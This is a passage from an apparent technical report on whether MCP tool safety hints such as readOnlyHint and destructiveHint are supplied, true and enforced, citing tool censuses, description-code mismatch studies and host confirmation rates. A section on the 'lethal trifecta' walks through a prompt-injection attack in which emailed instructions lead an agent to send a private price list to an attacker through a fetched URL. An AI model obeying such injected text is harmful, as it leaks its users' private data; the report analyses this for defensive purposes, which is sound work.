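This would not have caught the deletion in `monthly_sales`, because the developer changed only the code. OpenAI's plugin directory has the same gap, since it pins only definitions. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*, tells developers to resubmit an app even for changes behind the MCP server. That rule covers a change to the code alone, but OpenAI depends on the developer to report it.

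If the server runs on the user's own machine, the user can pin its code as well. Shen and colleagues recommend content-addressable packaging, in which a package's identifier is computed from its contents, so altered code has a different identifier. They also recommend signing tool definitions, which would show who published a definition and whether anyone had altered it. Neither measure establishes that the label was true, so a user who approved the version with the deletion would keep running it.

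### Classifying tools from their code

A host or directory could have software read a tool's code instead of relying on its label. Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker to do something close to this. It collects the tool's main function, the project's other functions that it calls (to a depth of three) and sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then judges from this material whether the description and code are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, a third prompt is used to compare the reasons and decide between them.

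Shi and colleagues tested DCIChecker on 400 real tools that they had also checked by hand. Of the tools it flagged, 96% had mismatches between description and code, and it caught 97% of the mismatches in the sample. With only the first question, the model caught 47%. Of the 197 mismatched tools, the conventional security scanners Semgrep and Bandit flagged 5 and 34 respectively. These scanners look for dangerous coding patterns and don't compare code with a description.

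The 97% probably overstates how well DCIChecker would do in ordinary use. It had flagged half of the 400 tools in the sample and passed the other half, but in the full collection it flagged only about one in nine. Shi and colleagues found five mismatches among the 200 passed tools. At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed nearly 380 mismatches in the full collection and caught about 83% of the total. That estimate is rough because it depends on only five cases.

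DCIChecker checks prose descriptions, not MCP's hints, but the same method could test whether a tool labelled read-only changes anything. In a set of artificial examples, it caught 39 of 40 tools with undeclared changes to stored data or system settings. It would probably find the deletion in `monthly_sales` if the command were in the server's Python code, but it could easily miss it if that code only called a procedure stored in the database. It also needs the source code, which the operator of a remote server may not provide, and it analyses only servers written in Python.

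### PostgreSQL's partly checked labels

A declaration can be partly trusted and partly enforced. PostgreSQL lets developers store functions in the database and give each a volatility label. `VOLATILE`, the default, means that the function can do anything, including changing data. `STABLE` and `IMMUTABLE` both mean that the function doesn't change the database. `STABLE` also means that it returns the same result for the same arguments throughout one statement, while `IMMUTABLE` means that it always does.

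PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories* calls a function's volatility label "a promise to the optimizer", which plans how the database runs a query. If a function is `STABLE`, the optimizer can replace several calls with one. Before release 8.0, PostgreSQL didn't enforce the promise not to change data. Since then, a `STABLE` or `IMMUTABLE` function written in SQL or a standard procedural language may contain no SQL command except `SELECT`, which normally reads data, so putting `DELETE` directly into one causes an error.

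The check doesn't extend to other functions that the function calls:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION purge_old() RETURNS void
LANGUAGE sql VOLATILE AS $$
  DELETE FROM orders
  WHERE placed < now() - interval '2 years';
$$;

CREATE FUNCTION total_sales() RETURNS numeric
LANGUAGE sql STABLE AS $$
  SELECT purge_old();
  SELECT sum(amount) FROM orders;
$$;
```

`total_sales` contains only `SELECT` commands, so it passes the test, but the first of them deletes the old orders. The total it returns still includes those orders, because a `STABLE` function works from the data as it stood when the calling query began. The first report therefore looks right, but the total in the next one is too low. Newer versions of the PostgreSQL manual still warn that, for this reason, the test is not "completely bulletproof".

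In *Re: When IMMUTABLE is not*, an exchange on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list, one participant wrote that labelling functions properly is the user's responsibility. Another said that procedural languages use the label to decide whether to run a function's database commands in read-only mode, and called this a "peculiar heuristic". The same idea is useful as an agent safeguard. If declaring a function harmless also restricts what it can do, a false label will often cause an error instead of an unannounced deletion.

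### Somebody still has to assign the permissions

Defenders of declarations can accept that labels aren't a security boundary and still argue that enforcement needs them. A database can refuse writes from a restricted account, but somebody has to decide which tools should use that account. An administrator with a hundred tools is unlikely to read each one's code, but can use the labels to sort them initially. GitHub's read-only mode supports this argument, because the hints let an operator use one option to remove every tool labelled as writing.

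The same mode also shows the reply's weakness. If the permission is based only on the label, a wrong label leads to a wrong permission. The reply is more convincing if the label selects a restriction that another system enforces. Suppose the shop's host gives every tool labelled read-only a database account that can only read. The mislabelled `monthly_sales` then fails when it tries to delete the old orders, so the shop loses the report but keeps its records.

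When a host uses hints to decide whether to ask the user, a dishonest server benefits from falsely declaring a tool read-only. This arrangement uses hints to assign permissions, so the server benefits instead from falsely declaring that the tool writes, which could get it an account with write access. The host can therefore assign the restricted account automatically, but a person should approve the broader one.

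The reply hardly helps if the user has no means of enforcement. Suppose the shop instead subscribes to a reporting service that keeps the order database itself and accesses it through its own account. The shop's host can't replace that account with a restricted one, even when the tool's label clearly indicates that it should. Unless the service offers read-only access as an option, the shop can only use the label to decide whether to make the call, and it must again trust that the service labelled the tool correctly.

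## Whether declarations are made and are true

A host that can't enforce anything can rely on a label only if somebody has supplied it and it is correct. Researchers can easily check whether labels are supplied, because a server normally gives its tool definitions to any client that requests them. To check whether the labels are correct, they have to read the code or watch the tool run, and few have done so.

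### How many tools carry hints

The largest count comes from Trofimov and Novikov's *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026). On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, and asked every server with a remote address to list its tools. Of these 9,234 servers, 4,838 listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and almost all the others failed to connect. They recorded each tool's hints without calling any tools, so they could measure whether hints were present but not whether they were true.

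One publisher, `io.github.pipeworx-io`, supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), and every one had all four hints. The results are very different without this publisher.

| Share of tools that | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Have at least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| Have all four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Have a `destructiveHint` that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declare a destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

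The figure in the third row is low because `destructiveHint` has no meaning for a read-only tool. About two thirds of all tools set it, but most of those are also declared read-only. Of the 12.9% of tools where the hint applies, roughly three in four are declared to make only additions.

The 3.1% is probably well below the share of tools that can destroy something. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to list and classify the tools in 40 code repositories from the same registry, and 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) counted as destructive. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Yao and colleagues also counted sending messages and running arbitrary commands, and their sample wasn't limited to remote servers. Still, a gap this large suggests that many destructive tools aren't declared destructive. Most of these tools may have no declaration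 rather than a false one, and a host that follows the specification assumes that a tool without a `destructiveHint` may be destructive.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that run on the user's own machine. He drew 400 at random from 7,258 packages on npm, a repository of JavaScript software, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. Only 195 started. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Developers had annotated every tool on 72 servers and none on 122, and the remaining server had no tools.

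In Afsar's sample, 41% of the tools had annotations, compared with 74% in the census. One large publisher accounts for about 21 of the 33 percentage points between them. The remaining difference could be real, since the studies covered different kinds of server. A company has to add hints to get its remote server into OpenAI's or Anthropic's directory, while someone can publish a package on npm without passing either directory's review.

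It could also be chance. The largest server in Afsar's sample had 300 tools, and because developers annotated either all of their tools or none, that one developer's decision moved the overall rate by about 11 points. The share of servers is a steadier measure, and 63% of servers with tools had no annotations.

A user who installs only well-known servers will see more annotations than the random sample suggests. When Afsar earlier ran the same software on a hand-picked set of reference servers and well-known community servers, 41.5% of their tools had no annotations.

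The lowest of the three counts is from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which found an `annotations` field on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%. Even that may overstate the number of tools with hints, because the field can contain only a display title.

### Why a filled-in field is weak evidence

A hint is more useful if someone examined the tool before choosing it, and the census gives reason to doubt that this usually happens. The most common combination of hints was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It appeared on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% when the largest publisher's tools are excluded. Trofimov and Novikov call it that publisher's template. Tens of thousands of identical labels may therefore come from a single decision. That decision may be right for every tool, for example if they are all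 lookup services, but if it was wrong for some, nobody may have noticed.

Software can also fill in hints that the developer never considered. In an example from PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, the developer sets `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`, but the framework outputs all four hints. The two extra values match the protocol's defaults, so they don't change how a careful host should act. They do distort a census of hints, because the developer appears to have made four choices instead of two. Kopf's default for Kubernetes webhooks does more harm, because it declares that a webhook has no side effects when the developer hasn't said whether it has any.

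StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes a system in which each of the company's actions declares one effect (read, write, delete, search or execute), and software computes the hints from it when the tool is registered. This prevents a tool from being labelled both read-only and destructive. A developer may also take more care choosing one of five plain words than setting four true-or-false fields. But if somebody marks a writing action as "read", the software will generate a wrong hint without any sign of a problem.

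Templates can also spread doubtful judgements. Nuxt's documentation offers sets of hints for tools that create, update or delete records, and the set for updates includes `destructiveHint: false`. MCP reserves that value for tools that only add things, but updating a customer's phone number normally erases the old one. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* explicitly count overwriting as destructive. A developer who copies the Nuxt example therefore gives hosts an assurance that is false under both definitions.

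Automated tests don't necessarily catch such errors. One project's test file, available through Glama, checks that every tool whose name begins with "list", "search" or "get" has `readOnlyHint: true`. The test uses only the name to decide which tools should be read-only. If a tool called `get_report` also deleted old orders, the correct annotation, `readOnlyHint: false`, would make the test fail, and the quickest way to make it pass would be to declare the tool read-only.

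The directories' rules ensure that hints are present, but not that anyone thought about them. OpenAI's guidelines no longer ask developers to justify each value in writing. Instead, an automated review flags suspicious values, and developers can appeal. This saves honest developers some work, but it also removes a step at which they might have noticed a mistake. Anthropic's rules give developers a reason to prefer `readOnlyHint: true`, since it spares their users confirmation prompts.

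There is some evidence that people or programs distinguished between tools when setting hints. In the census, 76.7% of the servers that had several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of hints. The distinctions were coarse, however, since a single combination covered 79.4% of the tools on the median server with hints.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

The best evidence on whether declarations are true covers tools' prose descriptions, not their hints. Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker, their program for comparing descriptions with code, on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python MCP servers. It could compare 17,030 of them, and most of the others had no description.

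They counted a tool as inconsistent if its code did something different from the task described, or if it had effects that the description didn't disclose. The description included the tool's name and the list of inputs it accepts, since a model sees those too. The second condition covered only undisclosed effects, so a description that warned of a write the tool never made would not meet it.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those it could compare. Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers (35%), but 8% of all servers accounted for 60% of the flagged tools. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat habits and code templates across a server.

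The true rate is probably a little higher. Correcting for DCIChecker's errors in the hand-checked sample gives about 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those compared, but the correction is based on only a few errors.

About three quarters of the mismatches concerned what the tool was for, and the most common fault was a description that promised more than the code delivered. Undisclosed side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of the flagged tools, which is about 470 tools, or 3% of those compared. These effects included heavy use of computing resources and data leaks as well as unannounced changes. Some tools had both kinds of fault but were counted only under the main one, so the number with undisclosed side effects may be larger.

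Some of the mismatches between description and code are serious. One tool's description said the user would have to approve an order before it went to a financial exchange, but the code submitted the order directly. Another tool was described as running database queries "safely" on a table of salaries, but it accepted any command and saved the changes. A third was described as converting PDF files on the user's machine, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

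These results can't be converted into an error rate for MCP's hints. DCIChecker would flag the tool that submits orders because its description is false, even if its developer had correctly labelled it as destructive. A read-only label on the PDF tool might even be true, since uploading a file for conversion need not change any of the user's data. Conversely, if a tool's description accurately states that it approves invoices, but its developer copied `readOnlyHint: true` from another tool, DCIChecker would find nothing wrong.

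The rate of false hints could be higher or lower than 13%, because a developer can more easily get one true-or-false value right than a paragraph of prose, but is also less likely to reread it. The study does show that developers often describe their own tools incorrectly, mostly with no apparent intent to deceive.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a larger collection, where 3,449 of 10,831 servers had descriptions that gave the wrong meaning for an input. The paper attributes this to a habit of writing the code first and the description last. Developers who work that way probably add the hints late as well.

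### Checking the hints themselves

No published study appears to have tested MCP's hints against code or behaviour for both false assurances and false warnings. Yao and colleagues come nearest. They identified destructive tools from source code and found that some are declared read-only or non-destructive. But they looked only for that error, so they would not have counted a tool that is declared read-only but adds records, because adding records isn't destructive.

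Two existing datasets could support a fuller study. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini, 2026) contains 2,297 validated projects, each classified by role, such as client or server. Trofimov and Novikov cite it when explaining that only an analysis of implementations could measure the gap between what tools declare and what they do. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) later used it to find applications that use MCP, not to check hints. The second dataset, *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), links tool descriptions to the servers' development records, which researchers could search for tools whose code changed while their hints stayed the same.

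So far, the evidence of false hints consists mostly of individual cases. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer whose submission had failed review suspected the cause was a tool that created a session on the company's server but was labelled `readOnlyHint: true`. The developer planned to change the value to `false`. This looks like an honest mistake, and OpenAI's review caught it before publication.

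An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines called incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection". That suggests such mistakes aren't rare, but OpenAI gave no rate and didn't separate wrong labels from missing ones.

Any study would first have to settle what counts as a change, and people disagree about this even when they understand the code. In another forum thread, *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a developer asked about a tool that generates a link to a checkout page. Someone recommended `readOnlyHint: true` because the tool created or changed no data. But if the shop's system stores a new checkout session for each link, the tool has created a record. OpenAI's current rules require `false` for a tool that saves something lasting or starts a process that keeps state, so the right label depends on what the shop's system does when the tool generates a link.

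Destructiveness is also hard to judge. Yao and colleagues gave two language models the same written guide and access to the same code, and the models disagreed in 11% of cases about whether a tool was destructive. Two people then labelled a smaller sample. Wherever they disagreed with the models' final label, the models had called the tool destructive and the people thought its action, such as renaming a project, was reversible or harmless. A study that reported 10% of destructive hints as false might therefore reflect different definitions of "destructive" as much as developers' errors.

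Running the tools would avoid some of the difficulty of interpreting code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a way to check the simulated tools that researchers use to test agents. The checker records the state of a fresh environment, calls a tool, and compares the result with a written contract for what the tool should change. It chooses some inputs that meet the tool's conditions and some that violate them.

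The same procedure would work for two of MCP's hints. A researcher could test `readOnlyHint: true` by recording the server's data, calling the tool and looking for any difference. They could test `idempotentHint: true` by calling the tool twice with the same arguments and comparing the data after each call. A single forbidden change would show that a label is false, but no number of runs without one could prove it true, because the tool might write only for an input that nobody tried, or to a system that the researcher wasn't recording.

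The researcher would also need a private copy of the server and its data, which operators of commercial remote servers are unlikely to provide. The results would probably be best for small open-source servers and worst for the hosted services that hold the most valuable data.

A passed test also goes out of date when the code changes. *ToolContractGate* (2026) presents a safeguard that can block a tool whose declared side effects have become more serious since approval. But, like pinning, it can still let a call through if only the code behind the declaration has changed. To close that gap, somebody would have to repeat the behavioural test after every code change.

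### State-changing GETs and reported harm

For HTTP, the Web Accelerator reports of 2005 show that some sites deleted data in response to GET requests, but not how many. Estimating a rate would require surveys of web interfaces or of sites open to cross-site request forgery, which this report does not cover. Rails and other frameworks changed how developers write delete links, so a rate from 2005 could be far too high for a new application but about right for one that nobody has maintained since.

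None of the MCP sources discussed here documents a case in which a host caused damage by acting on a wrong hint. The wrong labels in the OpenAI threads were found during review, and Shi and colleagues found their mismatches by analysing code.

That silence is weak evidence of safety. Backpack's users noticed within a day that their pages had gone, and 37signals could trace the requests to one program. A false `readOnlyHint` may leave no such evidence, as with the `monthly_sales` tool that deleted old orders. By the time somebody misses the data, the company will probably suspect a colleague or a software bug. It can connect the loss to the hint only if the host recorded the call and the tool's label at the time.

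## Whether a true declaration limits what a call can reach

If providers labelled every tool truthfully, hosts would avoid the mistakes that false labels cause. But hosts also need to know how much a call could change or disclose, and they often couldn't determine that from the labels.

### Two deletions with the same hints

Suppose a wholesaler keeps its records with an online billing service, and its agent has two tools for that service. `delete_draft` removes an unused draft invoice. `delete_customer` removes a customer and all their orders and invoices. For each order that hasn't shipped, the service also emails the customer, the warehouse and the courier to say it is cancelled.

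The agent calls `delete_customer` on a customer with 240 orders and 310 invoices. Fifteen of the orders haven't shipped.

| | `delete_draft` | `delete_customer` |
|---|---|---|
| Records deleted | 1 | 551 |
| Emails sent | 0 | 45 |
| `readOnlyHint` | `false` | `false` |
| `destructiveHint` | `true` | `true` |
| `idempotentHint` | `true` | `true` |
| `openWorldHint` | `false` | `false` |

Both tools delete data, and repeating either call has no further effect, because the record is gone and the service doesn't send the emails again. The only doubtful value is the customer tool's `openWorldHint`, which is `false` because its emails go to a fixed list of recipients, although they are outside parties. A developer who disagreed with that value could follow StackOne, which marks all its tools open-world because they call outside providers' APIs. Both deletion tools would then have `true`, and their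 hints would still match.

A safeguard that uses only the hints must treat these two calls the same way. It either requires confirmation for every destructive call, which interrupts the user over an abandoned draft, or allows them all without confirmation, including the one that deletes 551 records and sends a warehouse an instruction to stop packing.

The payments company Stripe offers a similar pair of operations, each a DELETE request that names one object. Stripe's *Delete a draft invoice* says that the deletion is permanent and fails if the invoice is no longer a draft. Deleting a customer is also permanent, but it immediately cancels the customer's active subscriptions and removes all credit card details, according to Stripe's *Delete a customer*. This cascade is milder than the wholesaler's because Stripe keeps deleted customers retrievable so that businesses can track their history,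 but a cancelled subscription may be worth far more than a draft. Even deleting a draft can affect another object. When somebody deletes a draft invoice at Square, another payments company, the associated order's status changes to cancelled, according to Square's *delete invoice*.

### A true-or-false value carries no amount

A hint value that calls for caution does not limit how much damage a call can do. A tool correctly marked `destructiveHint: true` or `readOnlyHint: false` could delete one row or a whole database.

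A true declaration can limit the kind of effect a call has, but not the amount. A tool that creates servers at a cloud provider can truthfully declare `destructiveHint: false`, since it only adds things. If an agent asks it for 1,000 servers instead of one, the declaration is still true, but the call runs up a very large bill.

### One label for every call

A hint describes a tool, but reach depends on the particular call. If `delete_customer` removes somebody who signed up yesterday and ordered nothing, it deletes one record, like `delete_draft`. An argument can also change the reach. Autumn, billing software that connects to Stripe, has an option called `delete_in_stripe` for deleting customers. By default, the call removes the customer only from Autumn. With the option set to true, it also permanently deletes the Stripe record and cancels all the customer's Stripe subscriptions.

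As with the catch-all `api_request`, a truthful label has to describe the tool's worst use. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents `execute_sql`, a tool that runs any query on BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A query might count last month's orders or drop the table that contains them. Google labels the tool destructive, open-world, not idempotent and not read-only, which is correct for the tool but greatly overstates the risk of the count.

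Google also offers `execute_sql_readonly`, which accepts only `SELECT` statements, and Google Cloud gives it the opposite value for all four hints. An earlier version of `execute_sql` also accepted only `SELECT` statements, but Google Cloud still labelled it destructive. It warned that a query could have side effects if it invoked remote functions or functions written in Python. For both labels to be true, the newer tool must prevent queries from causing such effects. Google's page for the newer tool doesn't mention these effects.

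A draft change to MCP would let a host get hints for a specific call before making it. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that must be marked destructive even though some of its calls only read. The host would send the tool's name and the intended arguments in a `tools/resolve` request. If the arguments included `"action": "read"`, the server would return a definition marked read-only and non-destructive. Hosts that don't send this request would still have the tool's ordinary hints, which describe the worst case.

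This would help with `manage_files` and Autumn's option, but not with the wholesaler's customers. The server would return the same hints for a customer with 240 orders as for one with none, because both calls delete something. The request also sends the arguments to the server before the user has approved the call, so the server receives any private text in them even if the user then refuses. SamMorrowDrums suggests that the same mechanism could later return cost estimates, which would state an amount, but leaves them out of the current proposal.

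### Steps the developer can't see

The developer who writes a label may not know everything the call sets off. Booking a flight looks like a single step to an agent, but Trofimov and Novikov point out that for the provider it is a workflow of unknown depth. The wholesaler's tool may come from a developer who knows only the billing service's public interface. If the billing service starts forwarding deletions to a marketing company, and that company removes the customer's contacts from its own lists, the developer may never find out. `destructiveHint: true` would still be correct, but the call would now also delete data held by another company.

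Some effects also happen after the tool has responded. According to *Delete a customer*, from the subscription-billing service Chargebee, the call only schedules the deletion, and the service permanently deletes the customer a few minutes later. A host that checked the data immediately after the call might find everything still there.

Hidden steps matter even more for an assurance that a tool is read-only. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's C# documentation defines a read-only tool as one that doesn't create, update or delete data "in any system". A developer can confidently say this about a tool only if they know what every service behind it does. Anyone who assumes the label is true is therefore also assuming a good deal about companies the developer doesn't control.

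### Where "external" begins

`openWorldHint: false` means that a tool stays within a closed domain, but it doesn't identify the domain. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. A tool that searches the company's shared drive could therefore be closed-world on an office server and open-world on an employee's laptop, even with the same code and files.

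Google's two BigQuery tools show how little a host can infer from the value. They query the same service, but only the general one is labelled open-world. The read-only tool may still return text that strangers wrote, such as customer reviews in a table. The maintainers advise treating anything a tool treats as external as a possible source of untrusted content. This is sensible when the host gets a warning, but it gives no protection if the developer considered the reviews internal.

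### Idempotence limits repetition, not damage

Chargebee's documentation marks its customer deletion as supporting idempotency, but the first call still deletes the customer's data for good.

`idempotentHint: true` also covers only repeated calls with the same arguments. Suppose the wholesaler asks the agent to remove inactive customers, and the agent mistakes a list of 500 active customers for the inactive list. It calls `delete_customer` 500 times, each with a different ID. No call repeats an earlier one, so the hint, though true, doesn't limit the loss.

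### What read-only does limit

`readOnlyHint: true` sets the strictest limit of the four. If it is true as the C# documentation defines it, the call changes no data anywhere. That would rule out both of the wholesaler's deletions and any cascade they trigger. If a user worries mainly about losing records, a true read-only label gives the host nearly all the information it needs.

The definition makes an exception for using computing resources, which can be expensive. BigQuery charges queries to the user's project, so an agent that repeatedly scans a huge table can spend a lot of money through a tool truthfully declared read-only.

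A read-only declaration also doesn't cover disclosure, which is the more serious omission. One tool truthfully declared read-only can put the wholesaler's price list into the model's context, and another can send it to an outsider in the URL of a web page it fetches.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

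- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally.

The attack relies on prompt injection, which works because language models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. An attacker could email the wholesaler instructions for its agent to find the price list and open a web address with the prices added to it. If the agent can search the mailbox and fetch web pages, it has everything the attack requires. The mailbox contains both the private data and the attacker's message, and fetching the page sends the data out.

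This attack needs both tools. The mailbox search can't send anything to the attacker, and without the search, the fetching tool has no prices to send. The Model Context Protocol maintainers call risk "a property of the session" rather than of any single server, because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

One server can also provide all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server could read strangers' public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests, which Willison describes as enough for an attack that exposed private data. The danger came from the agent's ability to combine these operations, and a true label on each one wouldn't have revealed it.

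Better declarations could help a host recognise the combination. A commenter whom the maintainers quote proposed labelling tools `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`, and having the host block any run that would involve all three. The existing hints can't support that rule because none of them marks private data, and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish a tool that brings in untrusted content from one that sends data out. SEP-1913, a draft on trust and sensitivity, would attach markers such as `sensitiveHint` and `privateHint` to individual results and preserve them as the data moved between tools.

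A host with such labels could apply the rule strictly, but many useful sessions would trigger it. An assistant that answers email, for example, reads private messages, some of them from strangers, and sends replies. Willison advises users to avoid this combination, which would mean giving up that assistant or having a person send every reply.

### Eight ways for external effects to go wrong

Trofimov and Novikov give an example of harm without an attack. An agent with a €1,500 budget for a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget by €100. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses €900 even though each tool worked as it should.

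They list eight such anomalies and work out what a tool would have to offer for software to prevent each one. In their census of MCP hints, they measured how often developers fill them in. Here they examine what the hints could express even if every developer filled them in.

| Anomaly | What happens | What the hints can express |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One operation takes effect twice | Only whether repetition is harmless |
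| Missing effect | A task finishes although a required step never took effect | Nothing |
| Orphaned compensation | A reversal goes out while nobody knows whether the original took effect | Nothing |
| Residue | An abandoned task leaves an effect behind | Nothing |
| Premature effect | An effect that may not last goes out before the task is settled | Nothing |
| Contaminated speculation | A completed task relies on something that another branch cancels | Nothing |
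| Conflicting effects | Two tasks change the same thing in an uncontrolled order | Only that outside parties may be involved |
| Phantom compensation | Somebody's reaction to an effect outlasts its reversal | Nothing |

Trofimov and Novikov find that MCP's hints can't fully express any of the eight required capabilities. Their model excludes false declarations, such as an irreversible tool declared reversible, so this result is about the hints' vocabulary and doesn't depend on developers being dishonest or careless.

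A lost response can lead an agent to repeat an action that already succeeded. Suppose `pay_invoice` makes a payment, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent's software calls the tool again, it may pay the invoice twice.

The alternatives are risky too. If the software assumes that the payment worked, the invoice may stay unpaid. If it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. If it abandons the task, the payment may be the only part of the task that stands. Databases that share a transaction have a procedure for settling such doubts afterwards, but an outside tool isn't part of the transaction, so the doubt remains until the tool offers a way to resolve it. `idempotentHint: false` is a warning against repeating the call, but it doesn't help the host find out what the first call did.

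Phantom compensation can happen even when the software has an accurate record of what happened. For example, a company can successfully withdraw an offer to a supplier, but that doesn't undo what the supplier has already done in response. Similarly, if the wholesaler deleted the wrong customer, it might restore all 551 records from a backup within ten minutes. But if warehouse staff had already read the emails and sold the goods to somebody else, there would be nothing to ship for the restored orders.

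No declaration about reversing the deletion could cover the warehouse's decision, because the warehouse is outside the system. The only remedy in the catalogue is to control when outsiders can see an effect, for instance by holding the emails for an hour. None of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov reviewed controls such outside reactions.

### Richer contracts

Trofimov and Novikov conclude that tools need fuller declarations, which they call transactional contracts. Several other papers from 2026 propose parts of such a contract.

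An idempotency key is a value the caller attaches to a request so the server can recognise a repeat. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the key comes from selected inputs, such as the details of a support ticket. If the same key arrives again within a set period (24 hours by default), the tool returns the first result without running again. This would prevent the double payment, though it could also suppress a second, identical ticket that the user wanted.

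Many tools don't accept idempotency keys. In the simulated services that *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) used to test agents, only two of the eleven write operations that were unsafe to repeat accepted one, and the paper describes that ratio as generous compared with many real interfaces. The agents used keys when an operation accepted them. The paper recommends a standard key argument and a status operation for every write, so that callers can check whether an earlier request took effect.

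A status query can establish whether the payment went through, but not always immediately. According to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), a query may accurately report that nothing has happened while the original request is still on its way. The agent would then pay again, and the first payment would arrive afterwards. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a verifier that permits a retry only after confirming that the action hasn't succeeded, but says a small window for duplicates remains if the underlying system doesn't support keys. MCP's November 2025 revision introduced an experimental form of status query, in which the server returns a handle that the client can use to check on a long task. But the client can lose the response that contains the handle, which again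 leaves it not knowing whether its request took effect.

Neither contract states how much a call will change. A perfectly implemented key on `delete_customer` prevents a repeat deletion, but the first call still deletes all 551 records.

Declared compensation would tell the host which operation reverses another, such as a `restore_customer` tool that reverses a deletion. That is useful after a mistake, but *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that a reversal can fail, cost money or be incomplete. A declaration that the deletion is reversible might be true of the database but leave out the emails.

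A preview is the best candidate for showing how much a call will affect before it runs. If the billing service answered a preview of `delete_customer` with "551 records, 45 emails", the host could ask the user about that call and skip the question for the draft. *Agent-First Tool API* already separates previewing a write from executing it. However, the preview has to measure what the call will affect. BigQuery's dry run returns statistics such as how many bytes a query would process, while Google Cloud lists the number of affected rows in the response to a query. A user could therefore learn in advance what a deletion will cost but not how many rows it will delete. The wholesaler's preview would also have to include the emails, which a dry run like Kubernetes' would miss if the service generated them only after storing the change.

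The numbers can also change if another order arrives between the preview and the call. The host could guard against this by sending a limit with the call, so that the service refuses to delete more than five records, for example. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* applies the same idea to money by tying each key to a maximum charge and requiring a gateway to enforce it. The limit is then enforced as well as declared, and if the wholesaler runs the gateway, it doesn't have to trust the provider to keep to the limit.

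*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal for dealing with the hidden steps behind a tool. Each outside system would accept an identifier for the agent's task, pass it on to every service it called, and be able to reverse all the effects linked to it. After the call, a record of those effects would come close to a list of what the call had reached. But the list would stop at the first service that didn't cooperate, and the identifier couldn't undo an email the warehouse had already received.

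Without an independent gateway, the host still has to trust the provider. A server can ignore a key, a preview can leave out a table, and a compensating operation can restore only part of the data. Trofimov and Novikov want contracts to separate established properties from assumed or unknown ones, which would at least show the host which properties have not been established.

Precise declarations are still easier to check than MCP's hints. No outcome can disprove `destructiveHint: true`, since a tool that can delete things need not do so on every call. But if a preview lists one deletion and the call makes two, the preview is shown to be wrong.

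## What agent applications do with the hints and what obeying them would change

Even a precise label protects nobody unless a host acts on it. In a November 2026 preprint, Yao and colleagues measured how often hosts do. They read the source code of MCP servers from 1,000 repositories in the official registry, and of 41 open-source hosts and software development kits (SDKs, libraries for building agents). For each combination of server tool and host, they checked whether the default settings require a person to approve a destructive call before it runs. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

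### Few servers ask for themselves

Besides labeling a tool, a server can use elicitation, which means sending the host a question for the user and waiting for the answer. It can also require an extra argument such as `confirm=true`, but the model can supply that argument itself without involving a person.

| What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
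| Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The main result for servers, from the first two rows combined, is that an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82 to 95).

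To get this figure, Yao and colleagues had a program search the repositories for tools that looked destructive. Two language models from different companies then read the code of a sample, and a third model settled their disagreements. This process identified 269 destructive tools. People who checked a smaller sample agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58 of 60 tools.

The search program was much less reliable. In 40 repositories whose tools the models listed in full, it had failed to flag 83% of the destructive ones. The 90% estimate adds these missed tools, so it depends heavily on those 40 repositories. It is still fairly stable, because leaving out any one of them gives a result between 87% and 91%. The split between unlabelled and labelled tools is much less certain, and the share with no label could be from 43% to 88%.

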